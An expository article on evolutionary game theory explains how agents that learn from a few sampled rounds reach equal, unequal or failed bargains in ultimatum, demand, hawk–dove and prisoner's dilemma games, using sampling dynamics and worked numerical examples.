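# How learning agents reach fair, unfair or failed bargains from small samples of experience

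## Bargaining games and learning from a few past rounds

Bargaining is how two parties divide a gain that neither can get alone. Game theorists have studied it since the mid-twentieth century, mostly by asking what well-informed, calculating players would agree on. Actual bargainers usually know less. For example, a buyer's agent, either a person or a program, might negotiate house purchases after seeing only three earlier sales in the district. In two of them the seller held out for most of the gain, and in the third the seller settled for half. The agent has to decide how hard to push using only these three sales, which are thin evidence about hundreds of sellers. The sellers' agents know just as little about the buyers.

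Evolutionary game theory studies how large populations of players change their behaviour over time. It can help answer three separate questions about where such a market ends up: whether behaviour settles at all, whether the division is equal, and how many deals fall through.

### Four games

In the *ultimatum game* a proposer offers part of a sum to a responder, who accepts or rejects. After a rejection both get nothing. With a sum of 10 the payoffs are these, the proposer's first:

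| Offer | Responder accepts | Responder rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| any x | 10 − x, x | 0, 0 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone, and the ultimatum game has many. In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) studied a version with a sum of 40 in which the responder's strategy is the smallest offer she will accept. Any offer from 1 to 40 is an equilibrium when it equals her minimum, since a higher offer costs the proposer money and a lower one earns him nothing. Only one of these forty equilibria is *subgame-perfect*, which means that every choice is the best one available when the player makes it. A responder offered 1 does better to accept than to get nothing, so her threat to refuse is not credible and the proposer offers 1.

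That pair is also the only *strict equilibrium*, meaning that either player would lose by changing their choice alone. A responder who insists on at least 15 and gets 15, for example, would lose nothing by lowering her minimum to 10. But people do not play the strict equilibrium. Gale and his co-authors recount that in the first of many experiments, in 1982, the most common offer was half the sum.

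Tracking forty strategies on each side takes eighty equations, so theorists often simplify the game. *The Best Experienced Payoff Dynamic in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Lahkar and Mahanta, 2025) describes the *ultimatum minigame*, in which players divide a sum a greater than 2. Proposers make either a high offer of a/2, which responders always accept, or a low offer of 1, which responders may accept or reject.

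| | Responder accepts a low offer | Responder rejects a low offer |
|---|---|---|
| High offer | a/2, a/2 | a/2, a/2 |
| Low offer | a − 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A low offer that the responder accepts is the only strict equilibrium. High offers can also be an equilibrium if enough responders would reject the low one. With a = 10, a low offer gives the proposer 9 if accepted and nothing if rejected, while a high offer gives a certain 5. The high offer therefore pays at least as well if no more than 5/9 of responders would accept the low one. In general, this bound is a/(2(a − 1)). *Ultimatum game* (2023) classes the responder's refusal as a non-credible threat, for the same reason as in the full game. The responder loses nothing by being ready to refuse as long as no proposer makes a low offer.

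The *demand game*, which goes back to John Nash, gives neither side the first move. Both players name a share at once. If the two demands fit within the sum, each player gets what they asked for; otherwise both get nothing. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, uses a sum of 10 and demands of 3, 5 and 7. Demands of 2, 5 and 8 make the contrast sharper:

| | Demand 2 | Demand 5 | Demand 8 |
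|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 5 | 2, 8 |
| Demand 5 | 5, 2 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Demand 8 | 8, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The game has three strict equilibria, in which the players demand 2 and 8, 5 and 5, or 8 and 2. Even the player who gets 2 would lose by changing, because any higher demand against an 8 makes the bargain fail. If players may demand any amount, every division of the 10 that gives both something is a strict equilibrium. Standard equilibrium theory therefore allows the equal split and many unequal ones, and gives no reason to expect one over another.

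Nash chose among divisions by listing conditions that a reasonable one should meet. It should leave nothing unclaimed and treat players in identical positions alike. It should not depend on the units used to measure a player's payoff, or on the presence of options that the players would have passed over anyway. Exactly one rule satisfies all of these conditions when the possible agreements form a convex set (any average of two agreements is itself possible). This rule, the *Nash bargaining solution*, picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no deal. If a buyer and a seller are dividing 10 and neither has anything to fall back on, an equal split gives a product of 25, while 8 and 2 give 16. The solution is unequal if the seller can get 2 elsewhere. If the buyer's share is x, the product is then x(8 − x), which is largest at x = 4, so the seller gets 6. Attitudes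 to risk also matter, because the gains are measured in utility. If neither side has a fallback, a seller whose utility is the square root of her money gets only a third of the 10 from a buyer whose utility is the money itself.

The fourth game, the *hawk–dove game*, has two actions. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2022) introduces it with a buyer and a seller who haggle over a house. Each either insists on a favourable price (hawk) or gives way to close the deal (dove).

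| | Seller insists | Seller gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer insists | 0, 0 | 1 + g, 1 − g |
| Buyer gives way | 1 − g, 1 + g | 1, 1 |

The number g, between 0 and 1, is what a hawk gains at a dove's expense. The strict equilibria are the two lopsided ones, in which one side insists and the other gives way. Two doves share equally, but either could get 1 + g instead of 1 by insisting, so the equal split does not hold itself in place as it does in the demand game. A third equilibrium, which is not strict, has each side insist with probability g. (In the general game a dove's loss, l, may differ from a hawk's gain, and the probability is then g/(1 + g − l).)

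### Equal shares and lost deals

A single meeting has an equal outcome if the deal closes and both sides get the same, an unequal outcome if it closes on different shares, and a failed outcome if there is no deal. Averages over many meetings can hide which of these occurred. The hawk–dove game with g = 0.8 is a stark case:

| State of the market | Buyers' average | Sellers' average | Deals lost | Equal splits |
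|---|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers insist, all sellers give way | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Each side insists 80% of the time | 0.36 | 0.36 | 64% | 4% |
| Nobody insists (not an equilibrium) | 1 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

Two hawks meet with probability g², here 0.64, and each side's average payoff falls to 1 − g². Arigapudi and colleagues call such a convention "egalitarian, yet inefficient", but only the averages are equal. Of a hundred meetings, 64 fail, 32 end with one party getting nine times as much as the other, and 4 end in an equal split.

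Despite the waste, sellers do better in the mixed state, where they average 0.36, than when buyers always win, where they average 0.2. The same ordering holds for every g because 1 − g² is larger than 1 − g. The side that would get less under an unequal convention is therefore better off with frequent breakdown. A single score that combines fairness with efficiency would hide this conflict, so the two need separate scores.

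Even players who end with no breakdowns may have lost money earlier. In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell simulated pairs of players in a demand game with demands of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. Each player kept a running tally of the partner's past demands and made the best reply to it. Two players who cared only about their own money reached the equal split in about 82% of 100,000 runs and a lopsided division in nearly all the rest, after about six rounds on average. Playing any of these equilibria from the start would have earned them an average of 250 each over 50 rounds, but they averaged 228. They lost the other 9% in early rounds, when their demands clashed or were too low to claim the whole sum.

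### How a population changes

Torsell's players faced the same partner throughout. Most of the sampling literature has large populations instead, in which each meeting is with a new opponent. The *population state* is the share of agents currently using each option. At random moments an agent gets a chance to revise: she looks at whatever evidence she has, picks an option, and keeps it until her next chance. Measure time so that each agent revises once per unit of time on average. The share of agents using an option then changes at the rate

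change = inflow − current share.

The inflow is the fraction of revising agents who choose the option. The current share is subtracted because agents get chances to revise at random, so an option's users come up for revision in proportion to their number (Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2019, *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*). If 30% of sellers insist and half of those revising choose to insist, the share of insisting sellers rises at a rate of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The equation describes average motion, which a large finite population follows closely.

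A *rest point* is a population state that the learning rule leaves unchanged on average, so that inflow equals current share for every option. Individuals may go on switching at a rest point while their moves cancel out. A rest point is *stable* if the population returns to it after a small disturbance, and globally stable if the population gets there from any start. Some states do neither of these things and yet do not fall apart. When every proposer in the minigame offers half, accepting and rejecting low offers pay a responder exactly the same. Under a rule that responds only to payoff differences, a small shift in the share of would-be rejecters then meets no force pushing it back. The population stays near where it was without returning. (*Stochastic stability* is a separate idea, about which convention a population follows almost all the time in the long run when mistakes are very rare.)

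If agents know the current population state, a strict equilibrium is stable under very weak assumptions. Sandholm and colleagues show that it can be unstable when agents instead test each option on a few random opponents. It is still a rest point, because every opponent plays the same strategy and one trial of each option is enough to identify the best one. But once a few agents deviate, some samples will include one of them, and an agent with a small sample may then deviate too. Whether deviations die out or spread depends on the payoffs and the number of trials.

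The outcome also depends on who learns from whom. In a *one-population* model, everyone draws opponents from the same pool and nobody can make their choice depend on a role. In a *two-population* model, buyers meet only sellers, and each side can develop its own habits. Suppose that hawk–dove players know the current state and move towards whichever action has the higher payoff. In one population, insisting has the higher payoff only while fewer than a share g of agents insist, so the share of hawks settles at g and some deals are still lost. With two populations, this mix is unstable. If the share of buyers who insist rises slightly above g, sellers do better by giving way, which makes insisting more attractive to buyers, until all buyers insist and no seller does. Arigapudi and colleagues report this as the standard result for rules under which the action with the higher payoff always becomes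 more common. Under such rules, one population goes to the mixed state, while two populations go from almost any start to a convention in which one side insists and the other gives way.

The same distinction applies to the demand game. An 8-against-2 convention needs a mark that determines who asks for 8, such as who is the buyer or who arrived first. A single population without such a mark can agree on 5, or it can get stuck in a mixture where one quarter demand 2 and three quarters demand 8. In that mixture, both demands earn 2 on average, a newcomer who demands 5 earns only 1.25, and 56% of meetings end with no deal.

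### What a small sample can tell an agent

A revising agent may have up to three kinds of information: the payoffs of her own past choices, opponents' past actions, and the full payoff table, from which she can work out what she would have earned by choosing differently. In *payoff sampling*, an agent tries each option a few times and adopts the one that paid most. She uses only her own payoffs and, as Sandholm and his co-authors point out, need not even know that she is playing a game. In *action sampling*, an agent observes what a few opponents did and plays the best reply to that sample, which requires both the opponents' actions and the payoff table. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (2020) recommends action sampling as a model of players who can reason strategically but do not know how common each action is. Both rules require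 less information than most evolutionary models, in which agents know the whole population state.

The price is error, and the binomial distribution gives its size. Put the buyer's agent from the opening into the demand game, and suppose that 70% of sellers demand 5 and 30% demand 8. A buyer who demands 5 earns 3.5 on average, against 2 for demanding 2 and nothing for demanding 8, so 5 is the right choice. But the agent has seen three sellers. If two or more of the three demanded 8, a demand of 5 would have earned at most 5/3 per deal against that sample, and the agent concludes that it is better to ask for 2. The probability of such a sample is

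3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216.

When most sellers are willing to split equally, more than a fifth of buyers with three observations will still concede to them, compared with about 2% of buyers with eleven.

These errors do not average out across the population, because they affect the inflow of agents to each demand. Even if no buyer demands 2 at first, the share who do starts to rise at a rate of 0.216, and it climbs towards 21.6% if the sellers do not change their demands. Once the share is near that level, a seller who samples three buyers has a 12% chance of finding at least two who demand 2, and the best reply to that sample is to demand 8. Against the whole population of buyers, demanding 8 would earn about 1.7 on average, while demanding 5 earns 5.

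In this example, the errors shrink as each side responds to the other, and the market returns to the equal split. Hard sellers started at 30% of the market, but only 12% of revising sellers now choose to be hard, and a market with 12% hard sellers would mislead just 4% of buyers. With other payoffs or sample sizes, each side's errors can cause more errors on the other side, and then even a strict equilibrium is unstable.

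## Choosing the option that paid best in a few trials

The buyer's agent with three sales to go on used action sampling, since she knew the payoff table and what the sellers had asked for. A bargaining program that records only how much each attempt brought in can still use payoff sampling. When an agent gets a chance to revise, she goes through five steps:

1. She picks the options to test. In most models she tests all of them.
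2. She plays each option k times, each time against a fresh opponent from the population.
3. She adds up what each option earned.
4. She adopts the option with the highest total.
5. If several options share the highest total, she follows a tie rule, such as choosing among them at random or keeping her current option if it is one of them.

Suppose that 80% of sellers in the demand game demand 5, while 10% demand 2 and 10% demand 8. A buyer then earns an average of 4.5 by demanding 5, 2 by demanding 2, and 0.8 by demanding 8. She tries each demand twice. Demanding 2 earns her a total of 4. When she demands 5, she happens to meet one seller who demands 5 and one who demands 8, so she earns a total of 5. When she demands 8, she meets one seller who demands 2 and one who demands 5, so she earns a total of 8. She adopts 8 because it earned the most in her trials, although it earns the least on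 average.

An action sampler tests every option against the same few opponents, while a payoff sampler tests each option against different opponents. The payoff sampler's results therefore depend partly on which opponents each option happened to meet, so an option can earn the most in her trials even if another would have earned more against every possible opponent.

### From a rest point to an equation

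Osborne and Rubinstein (1998), in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, introduced the rule with two examples. A newcomer to a town tries each road to work and keeps the fastest, but she may reject the best road because baseball traffic slowed it on the day she tried it. A bargainer chooses between being tough and being soft based on how each has worked out for her before, and another bargainer with different experiences may draw the opposite conclusion. The trials can also be imagined, based on similar games or on watching others.

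An *S(k) equilibrium* is a population state in which each option's share equals the probability that an agent who tests every option k times, and breaks ties at random, adopts it. Every symmetric two-player game has at least one. Nothing in the definition guarantees that a population will reach such a state or stay near it, and Sethi (2000), in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, added the missing dynamics. If x is the share of agents who use option A rather than option B, then

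dx/dt = P(A's total is higher) + ½ P(the totals are equal) − x.

The rest points of this equation are the S(k) equilibria. For a given k, we can calculate the probabilities because the number of A-users among the k opponents in each test follows a binomial distribution and the two tests are independent.

With one trial of each option, only the ranking of the payoffs matters. In the hawk–dove game, insisting earns the higher payoff exactly when the opponent in that trial gives way. The equation becomes dx/dt = (1 − x) − x, and half of a single population ends up insisting, whatever the value of g. As a result, 25% of deals fail, compared with 64% when g = 0.8 and agents know the population state.

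In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 1 + g and leaves the cooperator with −l, so defection gives a higher payoff against either kind of opponent. If agents try each option once, cooperation looks better only to those who meet a cooperator when they cooperate and a defector when they defect. This happens with probability c(1 − c), where c is the share of cooperators, so dc/dt = c(1 − c) − c = −c², and cooperation dies out. If agents instead try each option twice, and g and l are both below 1, cooperation looks better whenever they meet more cooperators in its two trials than in the two trials of defection, and the population settles at about 28% cooperators. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* proves that with k > 2 trials of each option, the share of cooperators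 rises with k but stays under 50%, as long as g and l are below 1/(k − 1).

Sandholm and colleagues published the general version in 2020. Their agents may test only some of the options and may use any tie rule.

### How a dominated option survives

An option is *strictly dominated* if some other option pays more against every opponent. Osborne and Rubinstein's example with three options shows how such options stay in use. Two people own two books each. Each values her own books at 1 apiece and the other person's at 3, and decides how many to give away with no promise of anything in return. Her payoffs are:

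| | Partner gives 0 | Partner gives 1 | Partner gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Give 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Give 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Sandholm and colleagues subtract 2 from every payoff in the same game and treat it as contributing to a public good. Each unit of effort lowers the contributor's payoff by 4 and raises both players' payoffs by 3. In both versions, each unit given lowers the giver's payoff by a net 1, whatever the partner does, so giving nothing is strictly dominant and the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to give.

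Let x₀, x₁ and x₂ be the shares of agents who give zero, one and two books. After one trial of each option, an agent decides to give nothing with probability

x₀³ + x₁(1 − x₂)² + x₂.

The last term covers the case where the agent tries giving nothing and the partner gives two. That trial earns 8, more than any other option can earn. If the partner gives one, the trial earns 5, and giving nothing earns the most unless a partner gives two in one of the other trials. If the partner gives nothing, the trial earns only 2, and giving nothing earns the most only if the partners in the other two trials also give nothing.

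This expression and the matching ones for the other two options give two rest points: one where nobody gives, and one where 52% of agents give nothing, 28% give one book and 20% give both. Agents in the mixed state earn about 3.4 on average, against 2 when nobody gives. Any one of them would gain by giving nothing, so they do better collectively because they misjudge their own interests.

Sethi showed that the state in which nobody gives is unstable. Suppose that a small share ε of agents give something. When a revising agent tries giving one book, she meets a giver with probability ε and then earns at least 4. When she tries giving two, she again meets a giver with probability ε and then earns at least 3. Either result beats the 2 that she most likely got for giving nothing, so the share of givers among revising agents rises from ε to about 2ε, and giving spreads. In Sethi's simulation,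 a population with 98% non-givers moved quickly and steadily to the mixed state, which is stable.

Osborne and Rubinstein proved a limit on how common such mistakes can become. At any S(k) equilibrium, a dominated option is chosen no more often than the option that dominates it.

### When a few deviants multiply

The argument about givers applies to any strict equilibrium, because when few agents deviate from it, almost every sample contains at most one deviant. Suppose that one agent in a thousand deviates and that a revising agent tests three options four times each. The chance that exactly one of her 12 opponents is a deviant is 1.2%, and the chance of two or more is below 0.01%. If she meets none, she picks the equilibrium option, which has the highest payoff against itself. As the share of deviants ε shrinks, the chance of meeting one falls in proportion to ε, and the chance of meeting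 two in proportion to ε². Existing deviants revise at a rate proportional to ε, so only samples with one deviant can produce enough new deviants to replace them.

Sandholm and colleagues distinguish two ways in which that single meeting can lead an agent away from the equilibrium option, s. Write U(i, j) for the payoff of option i against option j. A deviant who plays j is a *supporter* of option i if meeting her once raises i's total above that of s:

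(k − 1) U(i, s) + U(i, j) > k U(s, s).

She is a *spoiler* if meeting her once pulls the total of s below that of t, the option that pays second best against s:

(k − 1) U(s, s) + U(s, j) < k U(t, s).

Suppose agents test every option k times. The chance that the trials of any one option meet a particular kind of deviant is about k times that kind's share of the population. For each inequality that a deviant option satisfies, new deviants therefore appear at k times the rate at which existing ones come up for revision. With two or more trials, the population moves away from s if every deviant option satisfies at least one inequality; with a single trial, each must satisfy at least two. If no deviant option supports any option or acts as a spoiler, the population returns to s after a small disturbance.

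In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators support cooperation when 1 − (k − 1)l > 0. Defection is therefore unstable when l is below 1/(k − 1) and stable when l is above it.

In the book game nobody can be a spoiler, because receiving books never lowers a payoff. The totals below show how far a single giver raises the other options, when all the remaining opponents give nothing:

| Trials of each option (k) | Give 0, no giver met | Give 1, met a 1-giver | Give 1, met a 2-giver | Give 2, met a 1-giver | Give 2, met a 2-giver |
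|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 6 |

With one trial, every total for giving exceeds the total for not giving. With two trials, meeting an agent who gives one book can still make giving one look best, and meeting an agent who gives two can make giving either one or two look best, so the state without giving remains unstable. With four trials, the only remaining effect is that meeting an agent who gives two books makes giving one look best. Nothing makes giving two look best, so agents who give two die out. Once they are gone, nothing makes giving one look best either, so agents who give one also die out and the state without giving is stable.

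Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2022), in *Stability of strict equilibria in best experienced payoff dynamics*, turned this reasoning into a general procedure for agents who test every option. The procedure starts with a list of all the options except s. It removes any option that neither supports an option still on the list nor acts as a spoiler to the benefit of one, counting a tie as support or spoiling, and repeats this until it can remove no more. If this empties the list, s is stable for this k and for every larger one. In the book game with four trials, the procedure removes giving one first because it supports nothing, then giving two because the only option it supported is no longer on the list. For a game with 11 options, the procedure takes at most ten rounds, whereas the earlier condition in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* would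 involve checking 1,024 sets of options.

Spoilers can make an equilibrium lose stability and then regain it as k rises. In one of Sandholm and colleagues' examples, the equilibrium option earns 6 against itself and 1 against anything else, and the second-best option earns 4 against the equilibrium option. With one trial of each option, meeting a deviant spoils the equilibrium option's result (1 against 4), but each deviant produces only about one replacement, and the equilibrium is stable. Two trials double the chance of meeting a deviant, and one meeting still spoils the result (7 against 8), so the equilibrium is unstable. With three trials, one such meeting no longer makes the equilibrium option do worse (13 against 12), and the equilibrium is stable again. An opponent who lets a deal fail is a potential spoiler of this kind, since one failure removes a whole deal's payoff from a small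 total.

### What more trials change

As k grows, an option's average over its trials gets closer to its expected payoff against the population, so agents seldom adopt an inferior one. Osborne and Rubinstein proved that if S(k) equilibria converge to a population state as k goes to infinity, that state is a Nash equilibrium. Sandholm and colleagues extended the theorem to agents who test only some options and to any rule for breaking ties. They also proved that once k is large enough, every strict equilibrium is stable and the population converges to a strictly dominant option, if there is one, from any starting state.

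These results do not establish how large k has to be, but in some games a few trials are enough. Suppose two players are paid only if they choose the same option, and the three options pay 1, 2 and 3. Izquierdo and Izquierdo show that a convention in such a game is unstable if k is between 1 and the ratio of the best convention's payoff to its own, and stable if k is above that ratio. The convention that pays 1 is therefore unstable with two trials and stable with four. *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game* (2025) describes a similar change in a game with two conventions, where agents who try each option once can reach only one of them, but with a second trial they can reach the other for some payoffs.

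In other games, the effects of sampling persist at much larger sample sizes. In the two-population hawk–dove game, Arigapudi and colleagues found that when the gains and losses from insisting are large, the mixed state is stable for every common sample size below 20, although it is unstable when agents know the population state. More trials can also move a population further from Nash equilibrium before moving it closer. In a prisoner's dilemma with g and l both equal to 0.1, the share of cooperators rises from 28% with two trials to about 41% with ten, and defection is guaranteed to be stable only when agents make at least 12. The theorem about the limit is therefore a poor guide to what happens when bargainers try each option two or three times.

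More trials do not always make agents better off. Osborne and Rubinstein give a game with two options, called greedy and modest here. Greedy earns 2 against modest and nothing against itself, while modest earns 1 against itself and nothing against greedy. When agents try each option once, 59% of them are greedy and the average payoff is about 0.66. As the number of trials per option grows, the greedy share approaches 100% and the average payoff falls towards zero.

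Some Nash equilibria are never the limit of S(k) equilibria. For example, if two options always give the same payoff, every population state is a Nash equilibrium, but agents who break ties at random split evenly between the options for every k. Osborne and Rubinstein analyse a sale in which a seller names a price of 1, 2 or 3 for a good worth 4 to the buyer, while the buyer names the most she will pay. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to name the same price, whichever it is, but in the only S(1) equilibrium the price is 3 and the seller gets three quarters of the gain.

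Although the shares at a rest point depend on k, the sets of options that could be in use there do not. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2023), in *Strategy sets closed under payoff sampling*, call a set of options closed if agents who meet only users of those options always choose from the same set. For two-player games, the test is whether

the most that any outside option can earn against the set < the most that some option in the set is guaranteed against it.

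If the tie rule gives every tied option a chance, the options in use at any rest point form a closed set, whatever k is. In the book game, giving nothing is a closed set by itself. Giving nothing and giving one book together are not a closed set, because giving two can earn 3 against someone who gives one, while the best guaranteed payoff within the set is 2. The same check rules out every other set except all three options together. Any rest point with some giving must therefore include agents who give two books, the most heavily dominated option.

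### Which options agents test, and how they break ties

An agent with many options may test only a few of them. Sandholm and colleagues illustrate the consequences with sellers who can charge a minimum price or one of two higher prices:

| | Rival charges the minimum | Rival charges the middle price | Rival charges the high price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum price | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Middle price | 0 | 3 | 6 |
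| High price | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Everyone charging the minimum is a strict equilibrium. If sellers test all three prices once and break ties at random, it is also the only rest point. If they instead test their current price and one other, the equilibrium becomes unstable, and the population can settle in a mixture of all three prices. This is because a seller who has moved to a higher price has only a half chance of testing the minimum, so sellers return to it more slowly. Testing all three prices twice also makes the equilibrium unstable, because meeting just one high-priced rival in the two trials gives the high price a total payoff of 5, against 4 for the minimum.

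When agents don't test every option, some can end up using one that always pays less than some other option. In another example, option A always pays 1 and option B always pays 2. Option C pays 2 against A or B and nothing against itself. An agent who tests both A and B would never choose A. But if agents test only their current option and one other, and break ties at random, about 5% of the population uses A at the only rest point. C stays in use because it sometimes ties with B, and an agent who compares C with A will choose A whenever her trial of C is against another agent using C.

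Tie rules matter most at the borderline between stability and instability. In the book game with three trials, an agent who tries giving one book three times and meets one other such giver earns 6 in total, the same as she earns from three trials of giving nothing to people who give nothing. If agents break ties at random, half of these samples produce a new giver. An agent meets such a giver during her three trials of giving one book with probability 3ε, where ε is now the share who give one, so the inflow is about 1.5ε and giving spreads. If agents keep their current option in a tie, non-givers continue to give nothing and the state without giving is stable.

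Such ties are rare when agents try each option once and no two payoffs are equal. Sandholm and colleagues point out that ties are common when agents try each option more than once, and in games where players move in turn. In the ultimatum minigame, the tie rule alone determines whether a responder who meets only high offers would accept a low one.

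## Payoff sampling in the ultimatum game and the demand game

Lahkar and Mahanta apply payoff sampling to the ultimatum minigame and break ties in favour of the strict equilibrium, so tied proposers make the low offer and tied responders accept it. The share of proposers who offer half of the sum a is x, and the share of responders who would reject the low offer of 1 is r. Both shares are zero in the unfair equilibrium.

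### One trial of each offer

A proposer who tries each offer once gets a/2 from the high offer. The low offer brings him a − 1 if the responder accepts, which is more than a/2, and nothing if she rejects. He therefore adopts the high offer only if his low offer fails, which happens with probability r:

dx/dt = r − x.

A responder gets a/2 from a high offer whatever she had planned to do about a low one. Rejecting can look better to her in only one way: she happened to meet a high offer when she tested rejecting and a low offer when she tested accepting. The probability of that is x(1 − x), so

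dr/dt = x(1 − x) − r.

Adding the two equations shows that x + r changes at the rate −x². This sum falls as long as any proposers make high offers. If none do but some rejecters remain, their refusals soon lead some proposers to make high offers. Every starting state therefore leads to low offers that all responders accept. The last stages are slow, and about 2% of proposers still offer half after each agent has revised 100 times on average. Breaking ties at random halves the rate of decline to x²/2 but leads to the same outcome.

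### A second trial lets rejection spread

Now let everyone try each option twice, with a sum of 10. Two high offers bring a proposer 10. Two low offers bring him 18 if both responders accept, but only 9 if one of them refuses. A single refusal is enough to make him adopt the high offer, so

dx/dt = 1 − (1 − r)² − x.

A responder's totals depend on how many high offers she meets:

| High offers met in two trials | Total if she accepts low offers | Total if she rejects them |
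|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |

Against the same two proposers, accepting never earns less than rejecting. But she tests the two plans on different proposers. If she meets two low offers while testing acceptance, and one low and one high while testing rejection, she compares 2 with 5 and becomes a rejecter. Whenever the sum is above 4, she adopts rejection exactly when her trials of rejecting met more high offers than her trials of accepting. Counting the ways this can happen gives

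dr/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3x + 3x²) − r.

When x and r are small, these equations are approximately dx/dt = 2r − x and dr/dt = 2x − r. Each rejecter then leads about two proposers to offer half before she next revises, and each of those proposers leads about two responders to reject. The sum x + r grows at a rate equal to its own size, so the unfair equilibrium is unstable.

The growth stops at the only other rest point, where about 53% of proposers offer half and 69% of responders would accept a low offer. Lahkar and Mahanta show that the population gets there from every starting state except the unfair equilibrium. The population can't cycle forever because the −x and −r terms shrink the area of any region of states, and the area inside a closed cycle would have to stay constant.

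At this rest point, 53% of meetings end in an equal split, 33% with the responder taking the low offer, and 15% without a deal. With a sum of 10, proposers average 5.6 and responders 3.0, compared with 9 and 1 in the unfair equilibrium. Responders as a group gain a great deal from refusals, although each responder who refuses gives up 1.

The state is not a Nash equilibrium, because proposers and responders both make mistakes. Offering 1 earns a proposer 9 × 0.69, or about 6.2 on average, so the majority who offer half would earn more by switching. They offer half because one refusal in two trials of the low offer was enough to put them off it. Responders who reject low offers do so because they credit that plan with high offers they would have received anyway.

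In this account, some responders refuse low offers because they happened to do better on the occasions when they were prepared to refuse. They need not dislike unfairness. They do not compare their share with the proposer's, do not want to punish anyone, and do not know that a reputation for refusing could bring better offers.

The explanation relies on the strong assumption that responders learn only from how much each policy earns overall. In the actual game, a responder sees the offer before she answers, so she hardly needs trials to learn that accepting an offer of 1 pays more than rejecting it. If she compared the two answers using only the meetings in which she received a low offer, she would always find that accepting paid more. The model therefore suits agents who choose a bargaining policy in advance and don't track results by offer, such as a program that logs only its total earnings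 under a "tough" and a "soft" setting.

### Ties and the size of the low offer

With two trials of each plan and a sum above 4, a responder's two plans tie only if all four trials meet a high offer, which has probability x⁴. Lahkar and Mahanta assume that all of these responders become accepters. If ties are broken at random instead, half of them become rejecters, and the inflow of rejecters rises by x⁴/2. Solving the two rest-point conditions again gives 61% high offers and 62% of responders willing to accept a low one. If tied responders keep their current plan, the figures are about 57% and 65%. The tie rule changes how often people split equally, but high offers survive under all three rules, and the share of failed deals stays close to 15%.

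Keeping the current plan when tied also creates a rest point in which every proposer offers half and every responder would reject a lower offer. Sandholm and colleagues point out that agents who follow this rule will stay at any equilibrium in which each side uses a single option. This rest point is unstable, because once a few low offers appear, responders begin to switch to accepting them, and the population moves, slowly at first, towards the state with 57% high offers.

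Lahkar and Mahanta conclude that higher stakes make high offers more likely. If the sum, a, is 4 or less, a responder earns no more from one high offer (a/2) than from accepting two low ones (2 in total). She then adopts the strategy of rejecting low offers only if both of her trials of it met high offers and at least one of her trials of accepting them did not. When high offers are rare, this almost never happens, and the whole population converges on the unfair equilibrium.

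However, the low offer in their model stays at 1 as the sum grows, so the change at a = 4 comes from the low offer dropping below a quarter of the sum. Multiplying every payoff by 25, including the low offer, would leave every ranking of totals unchanged, and therefore the whole dynamic. Above 4, even the size of the sum relative to the low offer stops mattering, because a does not appear in the two equations. Proposers make the same share of high offers whether the low offer is 20% of the sum or 0.1%. The result is better read as a claim about how insulting the low offer is than about stakes. In experiments that raise the whole sum, the effect is the opposite. *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games* (Slonim and Roth, 1998) found that rejections were less frequent at higher stakes.

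### Three trials and more

The unfair equilibrium is unstable only if a single exception can mislead both sides. A proposer who meets one refusal in three low offers earns 2(a − 1), compared with 3a/2 from three high offers, so he switches to offering half only if a is below 4. A responder who meets one high offer while testing rejection earns a/2, compared with 3 from accepting three low offers, so she switches to rejecting low offers only if a is above 6. No value of a meets both conditions, so the unfair equilibrium is always stable with three trials.

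A large enough disturbance can still move the population away from the unfair equilibrium if the sum is above 6. For these sums, Lahkar and Mahanta find a second stable state, with 21% high offers and 70% of responders willing to accept low ones. An unstable rest point, with 7% high offers and 17% rejecters, lies between the two. A population reaches the second state if it starts with half of the proposers offering half and half of the responders ready to reject. If it starts with only a few high offers and a few rejecters, it reaches the unfair equilibrium. For sums of 6 or less, only the unfair equilibrium remains.

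The responders' side of the calculation extends easily to more trials. As long as a is greater than 2k, a responder adopts rejection when her k trials of rejecting met more high offers than her k trials of accepting. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* gives the probability that one of two such samples beats the other as

½ × (1 − the probability that the two counts are equal),

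where both counts are binomial with k draws and success probability x. This probability is always below one half. Under payoff sampling, rejecters therefore remain a minority of responders however small the low offer is, which is a prediction that experiments can test.

Proposers adopt the high offer when at least half of their k low offers fail. Setting both inflows equal to the current shares gives the following states when the sum is more than ten times the low offer. (Lahkar and Mahanta report that such a state exists and is stable for four and five trials as well, provided that a is above 2k, but they do not give its location. The last two rows come from solving the conditions numerically.)

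| Trials of each option | Equal split | Responder takes the low offer | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| 3 | 21% | 55% | 23% |
| 4 | 46% | 34% | 20% |
| 5 | 24% | 49% | 27% |

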